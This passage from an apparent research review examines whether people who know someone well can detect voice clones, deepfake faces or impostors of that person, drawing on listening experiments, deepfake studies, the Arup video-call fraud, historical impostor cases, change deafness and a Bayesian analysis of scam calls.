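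According to the abstract, only 37% of participants on average could distinguish the professor's real voice from the fake. In their review of 12 listening studies, Gohsen and colleagues repeat this figure and describe the professor as someone the participants knew. But 52 of the 102 participants were in a group where about two-thirds did not know his voice, and results differed greatly between the groups, which the average does not show.

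| Listeners | Number | Fakes called fake (of 11) | Real clips called fake (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who knew him only from online lectures | 19 | 6 | 4 |
| Students who knew him in person | 14 | 7 | 3 |
| Faculty members and colleagues | 17 | 3 | 5 |
| Others, about two-thirds of whom did not know his voice | 52 | 3 | 6 |

These counts are based on each group's majority vote. The original table's row and column labels seem to be swapped, because only the reading given here fits eleven fakes and ten real clips. The counts also match the percentages of fakes detected that Barnekow and colleagues report (55%, 63%, 27% and 27%). Seven fakes out of eleven is about 63%, and three out of eleven is 27%. The published figures are therefore shares of clips that most of a group got right, not shares of people or answers. The 37% is the average of the four, weighted by group size. A group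 in which 45% of the votes on every fake were correct would have scored zero, so 37% does not mean that listeners did worse than a coin toss.

The students who knew the professor did better than the mixed group, as expected if familiarity helps. Those who had met him did slightly better than those who had only seen him online, but the two groups differed by only one fake and one real clip. The colleagues did not fit this pattern. They had presumably dealt with him in person, some perhaps for years, yet they caught no more fakes than the group that mostly didn't know him. They also called a larger share of the real clips fake than of the fake ones.

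Barnekow and colleagues suggest several reasons other than familiarity for the students' success. The students were all 31 or younger, while the colleagues who took part were 29 to 64, so the students probably had better hearing. The students also worked with computers, may have tried harder, and may have replayed clips despite being asked to listen once. Evidence from other studies is mixed. Sun and colleagues report that older players of the 2021 version of Müller's game were easier to fool, but that experience with information technology made no difference. Barrington and colleagues found no effect of the listener's age.

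The real clips were recorded with a studio microphone, so the team added noise, reverb and other effects to stop sound quality from giving them away. Some participants said afterward that they had judged the clips by noise, reverb and a tinny sound because they could hear no difference in how the speaker talked. Anyone who did that would have called many of the altered real clips fake, which may be why two of the groups did so.

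This experiment does not settle whether people detect a clone of someone they know. Its 37% is not evidence that they fail to, and the students' better score is not good evidence that they succeed. The clone was also very different from one a scammer would use today, because it was made with an older system and from hours of recordings instead of seconds.

### Friends and family

No published listening test seems to have asked parents, partners or close friends to tell real recordings of someone they love from clones. The closest is a study of first impressions by Rosi, Soopramanien and McGettigan (2025), *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*. They recorded and cloned the voices of adults who took part in pairs who knew each other. Forty-seven of these adults rated how trustworthy, attractive, competent and dominant they and their friend sounded in both the recordings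 and the clones. Another 47 people, who knew none of the speakers, rated the same voices.

People who knew the speaker rated the clones about the same as the recordings or lower for trustworthiness, attractiveness and competence, while strangers tended to rate the clones higher. Participants gave better ratings to clones they thought more closely resembled the original. The researchers suggest that cloning systems even out accents and ways of speaking, which makes a voice more pleasant to strangers, though a friend would notice that some of the speaker's usual traits were missing.

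This is the best evidence so far that close familiarity makes people sensitive to what a clone gets wrong, and it has the right comparison group. But it doesn't test detection, because the ratings include no "real" or "fake" answers, so there are no hits or false alarms from which to calculate a d-prime. A friend can find a clone a little colder than usual and still not doubt who is speaking, since people sound colder on some days.

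A difference in average ratings can also be clear across 47 people but of little use to one person on one call. Suppose clones of a friend sounded half a standard deviation less trustworthy than recordings of the friend (an invented figure). An unbiased listener who judged by that impression alone would have a d-prime of 0.5 and would be right about 60% of the time. Real friends could do better because they could also judge by pitch, rhythm and accent, but we can't infer how much better from the ratings.

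Two smaller studies from 2026 are just as indirect. In the pilot study *Intonation Perception in Real and Synthetic Speech across Varying Familiarity Levels*, participants responded faster to the voices of people they knew and gave them lower similarity scores than strangers' voices. The paper attributes this to familiar listeners hearing finer differences. But the reported effect combines real and synthetic speech, so it could equally reflect a stricter standard for familiar voices, like the one Wenger and colleagues' survey found for famous voices. In *A barrier or a booster?*, by Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 17 listeners took longer to recognize fear in a clone of someone they knew than in a stranger's.

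Relatives might do better than any group tested so far, since someone sensitive to a partner's voice could well notice a clone's flattened accent. But relatives also tend to attribute odd changes in a voice to a cold or a bad line, which might cancel the advantage. Nobody has measured the net effect.

The experiment would not be hard to run, since Rosi and colleagues already had the recordings, clones, friends and strangers and only needed to ask each listener whether a clip was real. A version closer to the scam would play the clips over a phone line and include crying or shouting. McVean has said that her next tests will involve family and friends. Staged scam calls between relatives are more realistic, but their success depends on trust and pressure as well as on what the listener hears.

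No controlled test shows whether knowing someone closely helps people detect a clone of that person's voice. The claim that it doesn't help rests mostly on victims' accounts, such as Del Mastro's, which don't establish whether the voice was a clone.

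## Familiar faces, video calls and impostors met in person

A video call lets people check a caller's face as well as the voice, and a family can check an impostor who moves in with them in every way they can think of. If familiarity protects against imitation anywhere, it should do so here. The results for voices may not apply, though. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, asked people to tell real faces and voices from AI-generated ones, and found no evidence that those who did well with faces also did well with voices.

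### Why people recognize a familiar face in a bad photograph

Photographs of one person can look very different, because faces move and age, lighting changes and cameras distort. Jenkins, White and colleagues (2011), in *Variability in photos of the same face*, gave 20 British students a shuffled pack of 40 photographs and asked them to sort it by person. The pack held 20 photographs of each of two Dutch celebrities, but the students did not know the women or how many people to expect. They made between three and 16 piles, with a median of 7.5. Almost all of the 20 Dutch participants, who knew both women, made two piles.

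Someone who knows a face has seen it in many conditions and learned which differences don't matter, so they can still recognize it in poor security footage. Someone who doesn't know the face has only the pictures to go on, and can easily mistake a change in camera angle for a different person. People seem to learn how a familiar voice varies in much the same way.

Nearly all the British students' mistakes came from treating photos of the same woman as different people. On average, each student put the two women in the same pile less than once. The Dutch participants had almost no room to make fewer mistakes of this second kind, so the experiment shows that familiarity helps people accept the right person but provides little evidence on whether it helps them reject the wrong one.

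Familiarity may even make people more accepting. Jenkins and colleagues had other students rate 480 photographs of British celebrities for likeness. The students rated photographs of better-known celebrities as better likenesses, with a correlation of 0.95 between fame and likeness. The researchers concluded that people become more tolerant as they learn a face. In a test with disguised faces, reported in *Recognizing Disguised Faces*, participants matched more pictures of the same person when they knew the face, but they accepted pictures of two different people as a match about as often as when they didn't.

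Familiarity seems to help people reject a poor likeness. Biometric Update's *Humans more likely to notice fakes among familiar faces, research suggests* (2024) describes preliminary work by Sascha Frühholz of the University of Oslo, who used synthetic faces that resembled a real person to varying degrees. People were more cautious about matching a partial likeness to a celebrity than to a stranger. They accepted even a 40% likeness to a stranger slightly more often than not.

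### Fake faces of people the viewer knows

AI-generated photographs of celebrities fool people who know the celebrity's face well. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* (Kramer, Jones and colleagues, 2025), 115 people judged whether 100 pictures of famous people were real. Half were real, and half were generated with ChatGPT and the image model DALL·E. Participants were right 52% of the time, no better than guessing, and leaned toward answering "real". After each picture, they rated how well they had known the face beforehand. Greater familiarity helped them accept real photographs but made them slightly worse at catching fakes.

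Arisoy, Huq and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Spot a Deepfake*, found a similar pattern with video. They showed 24 people silent clips of about 13 seconds without mentioning fakes, and asked only whether the person shown was, for example, Barack Obama. Some clips were face swaps, in which software replaces the face in a video with someone else's. The familiar faces belonged to celebrities, and the "briefly familiar" ones to three unnamed actors whom viewers had just seen in a short introductory video.

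| | Fakes rejected | Real images rejected | Sensitivity (d-prime) | Response bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kramer and colleagues: least familiar faces | 34% | 41% | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Kramer and colleagues: most familiar faces | 29% | 21% | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Arisoy and colleagues: briefly familiar faces | 80% | 28% | 1.4 | −0.1 |
| Arisoy and colleagues: familiar faces | 68% | 10% | 1.8 | 0.4 |

(The last two columns are calculated from the published rates. For Kramer and colleagues, those rates are a statistical model's estimates for the two ends of the familiarity scale.)

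In both studies, d-prime, a measure of how well viewers told real from fake, was modestly higher for familiar faces, by about 0.4. But viewers were also readier to accept familiar faces as real, enough that they missed more of the fakes. Arisoy and colleagues write at one point that familiarity "offered no protection", but their numbers better fit their later description of a shift in the direction of errors. In the survey by Wenger and colleagues, by contrast, listeners were less ready to accept famous voices as real.

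Viewers' readiness to accept a familiar face as real matters a great deal for authentication. Arisoy and colleagues' viewers said "yes, this is real" to 90% of the real clips of familiar people and 32% of the fakes, a likelihood ratio of 2.8. For actors they had only just met, the ratio was 3.5. A "yes" from someone who knew the face was therefore slightly weaker evidence that the clip was real, even though viewers were more accurate overall with faces they knew.

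The same viewers correctly judged 95% of the clips in a set that mixed Tom Cruise, Obama and Donald Trump with human lookalikes. Someone familiar with the original can notice that a lookalike's face is different, but a face swap copies the face, so the viewer has to find faults in the copying.

Both studies have a weakness in how they compare familiar and unfamiliar faces. Image generators were probably trained on more pictures of the most famous people, and may produce better fakes of them. Arisoy and colleagues partly avoided this by drawing both groups of faces from Celeb-DF, a public collection of celebrity face swaps made by one method. But they added outside clips of the best-known people and had only three unfamiliar actors.

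The strongest result in favor of familiarity also comes from Celeb-DF. In *Conspiracy thinking and social media use are associated with ability to detect deepfakes*, Nas and de Kleijn (2024) showed 130 people, most of them students, 174 silent clips and asked whether each clip was real and whether they were familiar with the celebrity. Familiarity raised the odds of a correct answer by 124%, which would raise an accuracy of 75% to 87%. The true benefit could be larger because, as in the Spanish voice test, people may not have recognized a celebrity they knew in a bad fake. But about two-thirds of the clips were fakes, and they don't report the gain separately for real and fake clips, so some of it could come from people being readier to answer "fake" when they knew the celebrity.

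Their participants knew they were looking for fakes, and the best scorer won €10. Arisoy and colleagues' viewers only had to say who someone was. People who know a face may use that knowledge to look for faults when they have been warned, and otherwise just to recognize the person. That would explain why the two results differ, but nobody has tested it with the same clips. Even with a warning, knowing the face doesn't always help. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* used a single deepfake and found that people who knew the actor were no better at detecting it.

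Scores from Celeb-DF probably overstate how well people can spot current deepfakes. The dataset dates from around 2020, and *Detecting Deepfake Talking Heads from Facial Biometric Anomalies* (2025) describes the face swaps of 2019 as low-resolution and glitchy and those of 2025 as "nearly flawless". People are also no less confident when they make more mistakes. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), participants judged 79% of real videos and 72% of deepfakes correctly, but were equally confident about both.

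Almost all of this research uses celebrities. An exception is *EEG-Based Analysis of the Impact of Familiarity* (Tauscher, Castillo and colleagues, 2021), which recorded the brain activity of five people as they watched real and face-swapped videos, some showing their co-workers of more than two years. Software could use the recordings to classify a video as real or fake, provided that the viewer knew at least one of the two people whose features the swap combined. That suggests the brain registers something wrong with a colleague's altered face. But the study analysed brain signals rather than the viewers' own judgments, and the viewers saw each video at least five times. Whether a person would notice a fake of a colleague or a daughter on a first viewing remains untested.

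Kramer and colleagues found that comparison photographs helped more than knowing the face. When they placed two photographs labeled as real beside each picture, a new group of participants caught 56% of the fakes, compared with 32% without the photographs. People who had never heard of the actor could use the photographs too.

### The Arup video call

In early 2024, criminals used a fake video call to take about $25 million from Arup, a British engineering firm (World Economic Forum, 2025). According to the Hong Kong Government, an employee in Hong Kong received an email that appeared to come from the chief financial officer in Britain and invited the employee to a group video conference about confidential transactions. Everyone else in the meeting was fake. Police said the scammers had built the impersonations from video and audio they found on YouTube (Hong Kong Free Press, *Multinational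 loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam*, 2024).

*Deepfake British firm Arup falls prey to $25m scam*, an article on a financial news site, reports that the employee at first suspected a phishing email but was won over by how the colleagues looked and sounded. If that is right, the faces and voices persuaded the employee when the email had not.

The fake colleagues had an easy job, however, because the scammers had recorded the video in advance and it involved no dialogue with the employee. The supposed finance chief mostly gave instructions and then ended the meeting in a hurry, the employee recalled in The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million*. Further payment instructions came by instant message, as Hong Kong's security chief explained in The Standard's *Hong Kong sees three deepfake video scams since last year*. These messages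 were enough because the video had already convinced the employee that the finance chief was real, and the employee made 15 transfers.

The setting also discouraged checking. The transactions were confidential, the orders came from a superior, and several colleagues seemed to be present and did not object. We can't tell whether the employee would have paid after an ordinary phone call with the same script.

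The public accounts also don't establish how well the employee knew any of these people. The employee worked in Hong Kong and may have seen the London finance chief only on a screen, in which case the fake had to match very little. So although the case is good evidence that a fabricated meeting can get someone to transfer a great deal of money, it is poor evidence about whether people miss impersonations of someone they know well. The fraud came to light when staff contacted headquarters, according to the Macao Government's *Beware of Artificial Intelligence Scam*.

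### The Tichborne claimant

Relatives have also accepted impostors whom they met in person and could examine for months or years. Roger Tichborne, heir to an English baronetcy, disappeared in 1854 when his ship sank after leaving Rio de Janeiro. His mother refused to believe he was dead and advertised for him in newspapers as far away as Australia. A butcher in Wagga Wagga who called himself Thomas Castro answered. When they met in Paris in January 1867, she accepted him at once and gave him an allowance of £1,000 a year.

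She had not seen her son for nearly 14 years. Roger had been slight, while the claimant was heavy and kept gaining weight. Roger had grown up in France with French as his first language, but the claimant couldn't speak it. Before they met, she had noticed that the claimant's recollections differed from hers, and wrote that he seemed to confuse everything as in a dream. Roger's old tutor told her that the man was an impostor, but she continued to believe he was her son until she died in 1868.

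Andrew Bogle, a former servant of the family who met the claimant in Sydney, also accepted him. A cousin, the family doctor and many soldiers from Roger's old regiment later did too. Nearly all the other relatives rejected him, including the cousin Roger had hoped to marry.

The claimant sued for the estates in 1871. A school friend, Lord Bellew, testified that he had tattooed Roger's arm, and the claimant had no tattoo. The jury soon announced that it had heard enough, and the case collapsed. Investigators had also learned that on the evening he reached London, the claimant had gone to Wapping and asked after the family of a butcher named Orton. In 1874, the jury in a second trial found that he was Arthur Orton and convicted him of perjury. He later sold a confession to a newspaper, then withdrew it.

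### Frédéric Bourdin as Nicholas Barclay

Nicholas Barclay disappeared from San Antonio, Texas, in June 1994, when he was 13. In October 1997 Frédéric Bourdin, a 23-year-old Frenchman in a youth shelter in Spain, claimed to be him. Nicholas's sister flew to Spain, accepted Bourdin as her brother and swore to his identity so that he could get an American passport. Bourdin then lived with the family in Texas for nearly five months.

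Nicholas had blue eyes, while Bourdin had brown eyes and a French accent. Bourdin said that a child-prostitution ring had kidnapped him and changed his eye color with chemicals. He had also bleached his hair and copied Nicholas's tattoos, so tattoos, which had counted against the Tichborne claimant, helped Bourdin.

Nicholas's mother accepted Bourdin too, while a half-brother kept his distance. The strongest doubts came from people who had never met Nicholas. Charlie Parker, a private investigator, compared photographs and saw that the ears didn't match. Nancy Fisher, an FBI agent, distrusted Bourdin's story, and a psychiatrist who examined him concluded that he could not have grown up speaking American English. Fisher obtained a court order for his fingerprints and blood, and the prints identified him. Bourdin pleaded guilty to passport fraud and perjury and received a six-year sentence.

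### Hope, lost time and selection

The usual explanation is that both families wanted the claim to be true. This fits Lady Tichborne well, since she had spent years looking for a living son and excused every mistake the claimant made. In the terms used for the listening tests, hope would be a strong response bias toward "real". She could have seen how the claimant differed from Roger and still accepted him.

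Hope explains less about Bogle and the soldiers, who had not lost a son. The relatives who rejected the claimant had a motive to do so, because a living Roger would have taken the estates from the infant who had inherited them. Their refusal therefore doesn't clearly show that familiarity protected them. In the Barclay case, Bourdin later alleged that some of the family knew he wasn't Nicholas because they knew what had happened to the boy. The family denied it, and nobody has been charged. If he was right, those relatives were never fooled, and their acceptance is not evidence about how well people recognize someone they know.

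Both families' knowledge was also out of date. A man changes between 24 and 38, as does a boy between 13 and 16, so they could not expect an exact match. One impostor told of a shipwreck and years in the Australian bush, the other of kidnapping and abuse, and either history could explain almost any difference. Someone who accepts such a history gets little help from a detailed memory of the person, because a mismatch seems almost as likely from the real relative as from an impostor. A parent on the phone with a daughter she spoke to yesterday is much better able to detect an impostor, at least until the caller gives a reason for sounding strange.

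These cases are famous because the impostors got so far. Impostors whom families reject at once rarely become well known, so two successes can't show how often relatives are fooled. Impostors who were never exposed are also missing from the record, so the true rate could be higher or lower than the stories suggest. In a less famous attempt after his release, Bourdin claimed to be Léo Balley, a French boy missing since 1996, but a DNA test proved that he wasn't.

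## How expectation keeps people from noticing a change

In nearly all the tests described so far, researchers asked people to make a judgment, such as whether a clip was real or whether two clips came from one person. Nobody asks a parent that when the phone rings, so to catch a fake, she first has to think of the possibility herself. People often miss differences they would easily hear if told to listen for them.

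### A different person on the line

In *When less is heard than meets the ear*, Fenn, Shintel and colleagues (2011) studied change deafness, the failure to notice that a speaker has changed. They phoned people who believed they were taking part in a study of memories of smells. A young woman said she would ask twelve questions, but after the third another interviewer, usually also a woman, took over without saying so. At the end, a "supervisor" came on the line and asked increasingly pointed questions, from whether anything unusual had happened to whether the voice had changed.

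Jarrett (2011), in *Change deafness*, an article for the British Psychological Society, gives the results of four of the five experiments.

| What changed | Warning beforehand | Noticed |
|---|---|---|
| One woman to another, first experiment | No | 1 of 16 |
| One woman to another, second experiment | No | 1 of 24 |
| One interviewer to another | Yes | 9 of 12 |
| A woman to a man | No | 11 of 12 |

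In the first two experiments, nobody remarked on the change during the call. Warning people made them much more likely to notice it. Six of the nine who noticed could name the exact moment of the switch, so the warning did more than make people readier to say they had heard something. The women's voices were fairly similar, with average pitches at most three semitones apart. When the difference was as large as that between a woman's voice and a man's, people noticed it without any warning.

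The listeners did remember something about the voices. When they later heard one of the interviewers alongside a stranger, they picked the interviewer 74% of the time. But they chose the first interviewer about as often as the second, which suggests they had kept only a rough impression that fitted both women. Fenn and colleagues conclude that people don't continuously monitor a voice in fine detail during a conversation. In face-to-face talk the other person doesn't turn into someone else, so listeners can safely focus on what that person is saying.

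Vitevitch (2003), in *Change Deafness*, had already found a milder version of this in the laboratory. Students repeated 100 recorded words as fast as they could, and halfway through the list one man's voice replaced another's. Five of 12 students missed the change when it came after a one-minute break, and eight of 14 missed it when there was no break. The two voices were not hard to tell apart. Another 20 students, who only had to say whether pairs of words were in the same voice, recognized over 90% of the changes with few false alarms (a d-prime of 3 or more).

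Students who missed the change in speaker later repeated easy words faster than before, as did students for whom the speaker never changed. Vitevitch takes this as a sign that those who missed the change were paying attention to the words. However, the groups were very small and the measure is indirect.

Vitevitch also included 12 students whose speaker never changed, and none of them reported a change. People who miss many real changes but almost never report a false one have a strong response bias toward "nothing changed". *Change deafness for real spatialized environmental scenes* describes the same pattern for sounds other than speech, where listeners answered "yes" only when they were quite certain. Some apparent deafness may therefore be caution about reporting a change, but caution can't easily explain why people on the phone denied a change even when the supervisor asked about it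 directly.

People can fail to notice that someone has been replaced, even while looking at the replacement. In *Failure to detect changes to people during a real-world interaction* (Simons and Levin, 1998), an experimenter with a map stopped pedestrians at Cornell University to ask for directions. Two men carrying a door then walked between them, and the experimenter changed places behind it with one of the carriers, who differed in clothes and height and had a clearly different voice. Only seven of the 15 pedestrians noticed. All seven were students of about the experimenters' age, and those who missed the change were older.

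Simons and Levin suspected that the students had noticed the change because they saw the experimenter as a member of their own group and so paid attention to his individual features. When they repeated the experiment with both men dressed as construction workers, only four of 12 students noticed. One who didn't said she had just seen a construction worker. She had remembered only the type of person, which was the same for both men.

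None of these people knew the speaker. They had heard a voice for three questions or seen a face for about 15 seconds. A parent knows her daughter's voice far better, and might well notice a random stranger taking over mid-call as easily as Fenn's listeners noticed a man taking over. But a good clone sounds much more like the daughter than a random stranger does. Whether the parent would notice the remaining difference may depend on whether she is listening for it, and these experiments suggest that she wouldn't be by default.

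### When the words fit the speaker

What someone says also affects whose voice people think they hear. Warnke and de Ruiter (2023), in *Top-down effect of dialogue coherence on perceived speaker identity*, played 60 people pairs of short remarks and asked whether one person or two had spoken. The same person had spoken both remarks in every pair. After "We just moved into a new house", the second remark might be "Come by", which the same speaker might add, or "Where?", which a listener might ask. Participants heard a single speaker in 82% of the pairs that made sense for one person and in 61% of those that made sense for two. The difference disappeared when the researchers scrambled the word order, so the sound of the recordings had not caused it.

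Participants may have been reluctant to answer "same" every time, and Warnke and de Ruiter warn that the effect could be weaker in everyday conversation. The experiment shows that unsuitable words can make people hear a change of speaker where there is none, but it didn't test whether suitable words can hide a real change. That second effect is the one that would help a scammer impersonating a daughter after reading her social media posts.

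A Swedish experiment comes closer to that case, and it included people who knew the imitated voice. In *Who knows Carl Bildt?* (Zetterholm, Sullivan and colleagues, 2003), a professional imitator spoke as Bildt, a former prime minister of Sweden. Some listeners heard him give a political speech, and others heard him explain how to bake a cake. They then heard clips of six men, including the real Bildt and the imitator using his own voice, and said whether each was the man from the first recording. The correct answer was the imitator, but listeners mostly chose Bildt.

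Among listeners who knew Bildt's voice, 75% of the "yes" answers went to him after the political speech and 54% after the cake recipe. Among those who did not know his voice, the figures were 45% and 37%. Knowing the voice therefore made listeners more likely to mistake the imitation for Bildt with both topics, because they correctly heard a resemblance.

Zetterholm and colleagues also conclude that the topic influenced listeners who knew Bildt more than those who didn't, because hearing a politician's voice led the first group to expect politics. The evidence for this is weaker. The topic had a statistically significant effect only among listeners who knew him, but the other group had just 46 people, too few to reveal a modest effect. A direct comparison of the topic's effect in the two groups found no significant difference.

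### An interview with a synthetic voice

Wenger and colleagues ran deceptive interviews in which participants heard a fake voice when they weren't expecting one. The participants were 14 computer science students, some of whom did research on security or machine learning. They had signed up for a study of speech recognition and privacy, and two researchers from their own department interviewed them on Zoom. One researcher spoke normally, while the other played prepared clips of their own cloned voice from an iPad held near the computer's microphone. Everyone kept their cameras off, supposedly to protect the student's privacy.

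The fake voice asked three of the eight questions. It asked how often the student used speech recognition, then asked them to open a website from a link in the chat, and finally asked for their student ID number. All 14 students answered, visited the site and gave their ID number, and none showed any hesitation.

In ten of the interviews, the real interviewer had explained at the start that the other interviewer was unwell and would say little. When the researchers revealed the deception, four students said that something had seemed off about the voice, and according to the paper all four came from the interviews without this excuse. If the excuse had made no difference, there would be a one in 1,001 chance that all the doubters were in that group of four. Seven students said the illness had settled any concerns they had. One had worried about how sick the interviewer sounded.

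The count of four is probably too low. The paper quotes a fifth student, also from an interview without the excuse, who called the voice "very obviously" fake but kept quiet after experience with other deception studies. A sixth found it "pretty weird" but went along out of trust in the two interviewers. Several students therefore noticed that something was wrong, and their compliance doesn't show that they believed the voice was real. Suspicious students blamed a cold or a cheap microphone, or thought it would be insulting to comment. The real interviewer's presence reassured some, as did receiving the invitation through the department's own channels.

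The same software did much worse in the team's survey, where people judged the voices. One version of the survey mentioned fake speech in its title and instructions, and people who took it were more skeptical of most speakers' faked voices. Michelle Obama's was the only famous voice for which the warning made no significant difference.

The interviews provide little evidence about the effect of familiarity. Seven of the students did not know the fake interviewer's voice at all, two knew it slightly, and only five knew it moderately well or better. Wenger and colleagues note that those who knew the voices behaved like those who didn't, and infer that the setting matters more. But every student complied, so there was no difference in compliance for familiarity to explain. The requests were also mild. A student ID number is not very sensitive, as one participant pointed out, though another was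 glad that nobody had asked for bank account details, because they would have shared them.

### When blaming a cold is reasonable

People who blame a cold for a familiar person's strange voice are usually right, because colds are much more common than voice clones. How much the strange voice should make them suspect a fake depends on how much better a fake explains it than a cold does, and on how likely a fake was to begin with.

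The likelihood ratio, as defined earlier, captures the first. The second is the prior, meaning the odds that the call is real before the listener considers the voice. Bayes' rule combines them:

odds of real after hearing the voice = prior odds of real × likelihood ratio

People in the Wenger survey rejected 79.9% of fake clips of famous voices and 6.9% of real ones. If a mother judged her daughter's voice exactly as well, a fake would be nearly 12 times as likely to sound wrong to her as her daughter's real voice.

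Suppose that one in 10,000 calls that seem to come from the daughter is fake. Of the 9,999 real calls, about 690 will sound wrong because of a bad line or a sore throat. The one fake call will probably sound wrong too. A call that sounds wrong therefore has only about a 0.12% chance of being fake, and a mother who blames the line or a sore throat will be right more than 99.8% of the time.

An urgent request for money makes a fake call much more likely. Suppose one call in 10,000 is fake and always includes such a request, while only one in 10,000 of the daughter's real calls does. Then about half of the calls with an urgent request for money are fake, and when the voice on one of them sounds wrong, the call is fake about 92% of the time. Neither the mother's hearing nor the voice has changed, but the request has raised the prior probability of a fake. She should now take seriously a flaw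 that she was right to ignore on every earlier call.

These priors are invented, since nobody knows what share of urgent money calls are fake. But the conclusion can still hold if the share is below half. For the same listener, a voice that sounds wrong is as likely to be fake as real when about 8% of such calls are fake.

The table shows how the answer changes with the prior, and also what the mother should think when the voice sounds right. For older clones, it uses the rates at which people in the survey answered "same person": 76.4% for real clips of famous speakers and 4.1% for fakes. For newer clones, it uses the medians Barrington and colleagues found with strangers' voices, 100% and 83%.

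| Share of such calls that are fake | Chance of a fake if the voice sounds wrong | If it sounds right, older clone | If it sounds right, newer clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.12% | 0.0005% | 0.008% |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 0.05% | 0.8% |
| 1 in 2 | 92% | 5% | 45% |

If half of urgent calls are fake, recognizing the caller's voice would have cut the chance of a fake from 50% to 5% with older voice clones. With newer clones, it cuts the chance only to 45%. A mother who says "it was her voice" has therefore learned almost nothing about who is calling, unless she is much better at telling a clone from the real voice than Barrington's listeners were.

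When a caller is distressed, the voice is weaker evidence of whether the call is fake, whether it sounds right or wrong. The 6.9% comes from ordinary recordings of public figures, and a daughter who is crying after a real accident will sound wrong far more often than that. If she sounded wrong half the time (another invented figure), a strange voice on an urgent call would be fake about 62% of the time instead of 92%. The chance that the call is fake therefore stays closer to what the request alone implies.

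### Missing what is rare

When fakes are rare, someone who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should demand stronger evidence before calling something fake. People checking faces seem to do this, and so they miss a larger share of the fakes. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* cites an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which people compared pairs of faces. They missed 25% of the mismatches when half of the pairs were mismatched, but nearly 50% when only a tenth were.

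In *You shall not pass*, a study of fake IDs, participants made more errors on whichever type of face pair was rarer, same-person or different-person. When only 20% of the pairs showed the same person, for example, they made more errors on those pairs. This points to a shift in response bias, because if they had become worse at comparing faces, they would have made more errors on both types.

The effect does not always appear. According to *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, two other studies found no significant difference in performance when mismatches were rare, though in several experiments people became more inclined to answer "match". This shift is harmless if both errors are equally serious, but not at a border or on a call about $20,000, where a missed fake can do far more damage than a moment's unnecessary suspicion.

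Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson found in *When experience does not promote expertise* (2021) that security professionals also failed to detect rare fake IDs. Almost every document a screener sees is genuine, which may teach the screener to expect the next one to be genuine too, much as people stop checking a machine that is nearly always right.

*You shall not pass* estimates that probably under 1% of real travelers carry a fake ID, and argues that laboratory tests therefore understate how many fakes get through. Fake calls from a daughter are even rarer. A parent may have answered thousands of real calls from her and never a fake one. If rarity affects voices as it does faces, years of knowing the daughter will have made the parent better at recognizing her voice but also less inclined to doubt it.

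## Trust between close people and the pressure of the call

A mother who thinks she is hearing her daughter's voice still has to decide whether to believe what the caller says. Truth bias, the tendency to judge messages honest more often than the facts warrant, is a form of response bias and is separate from the ability to tell a lie from the truth. A father who believes his son's lie may have noticed nothing wrong, or he may have noticed something and given his son the benefit of the doubt.

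Researchers usually test lie detection by playing people a set of statements, half of them lies. The National Communication Association's *To Catch a Liar* (2009) reports average accuracy of about 54% across more than 200 published studies, where guessing would give 50%. Incentives don't seem to help much. In *Why Don't People Lie More?*, online participants who had an incentive to judge videos about news events correctly still did little better than chance.

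An unbiased judge who is right 54% of the time has a d-prime of only 0.2. If the same judge developed a truth bias (a c of 0.5), they would catch 34% of lies instead of 54%, but accept 73% of true statements instead of 54%. Overall accuracy would barely change, from 54% to 53.5%, so it can hide a truth bias that matters a great deal to someone on the phone with a liar.

In all of these studies, the speaker may be lying but is who they claim to be. In a family emergency scam, a stranger pretends to be the daughter. The studies can therefore show how readily people believe someone they are close to, but not how well they notice that they are talking to someone else.

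### Whether closeness makes people miss lies

In 1986, McCornack and Parks proposed that people grow confident that they can read someone they are close to. This confidence, they argued, strengthens their truth bias, the tendency to assume that the person is honest, and so they miss more lies. *A Longitudinal Study of the Development of Emotional Deception Detection* (Morris, Sternglanz and colleagues, 2016) cites a 1992 study of romantic couples by Levine and McCornack as the main support for this. In that study, people who were more confident that they could read their partner had a stronger truth bias and detected lies less accurately.

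In *Can parents detect 8- to 16-year-olds' lies?*, Evans, Bender and Lee (2016) showed people videos of children saying, truthfully or not, whether they had peeked at the answers to a test. The judges were parents watching their own child, parents watching other people's children, and undergraduates without children. All three groups detected lies at chance level. Parents watching their own child had a much stronger truth bias than the other two groups. Every group was highly confident (70% to 76%), but confidence did not predict accuracy.

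This fits only part of the theory. Average confidence differed by at most six percentage points between the groups, so closeness added little confidence, probably too little to explain the parents' much greater trust. Evans and colleagues suggest that the bias leads parents to miss their children's lies. It probably does make them miss more lies, but also make fewer false accusations. It can't explain why their overall accuracy was at chance, because the students and the other parents were less biased and did no better. The parents' more basic problem was poor sensitivity, since years of living with a child had not taught them to tell the child's true denials from false ones on video.

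People may also miss a lie because they would rather not know the truth. In a 1999 study by Anderson that Morris and colleagues describe, people judged whether their partner and a stranger were lying about finding someone else attractive. Partners were less accurate than strangers, particularly when the truth would have threatened the relationship. A mother who gets a scam call has the opposite motive, because she would be delighted to learn that the kidnapping is a lie. But she hesitates to hang up because her daughter might really be in danger.

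### Friends who became easier to read

The best evidence that closeness helps comes from new friendships. Morris and colleagues recruited 45 pairs of students who had met less than a month earlier. One friend watched funny and sad film clips on camera, sometimes showing their real feelings and sometimes faking the opposite. The other watched recordings of their friend and of a stranger, and judged which expressions were genuine. Five months later, the pairs repeated the procedure, and the judges also rerated the first recordings.

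Overall, judges were right 61% of the time about their friends and 48% about strangers. They did not seem to favor friends when rating how genuine each face looked. Averaged over real and faked expressions, their ratings were about 5.0 for friends and 4.9 for strangers on a nine-point scale. Judges were better at telling real expressions from faked ones when the face was a friend's, which the 1986 theory does not predict.

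| Judgments correct | At 1 month | Same recordings, at 6 months | New recordings, at 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close friends judging each other | 56% | 56% | 66% |
| Close friends judging a stranger | 50% | 48% | 38% |
| Less close friends judging each other | 64% | 64% | 60% |
| Less close friends judging a stranger | 48% | 50% | 55% |

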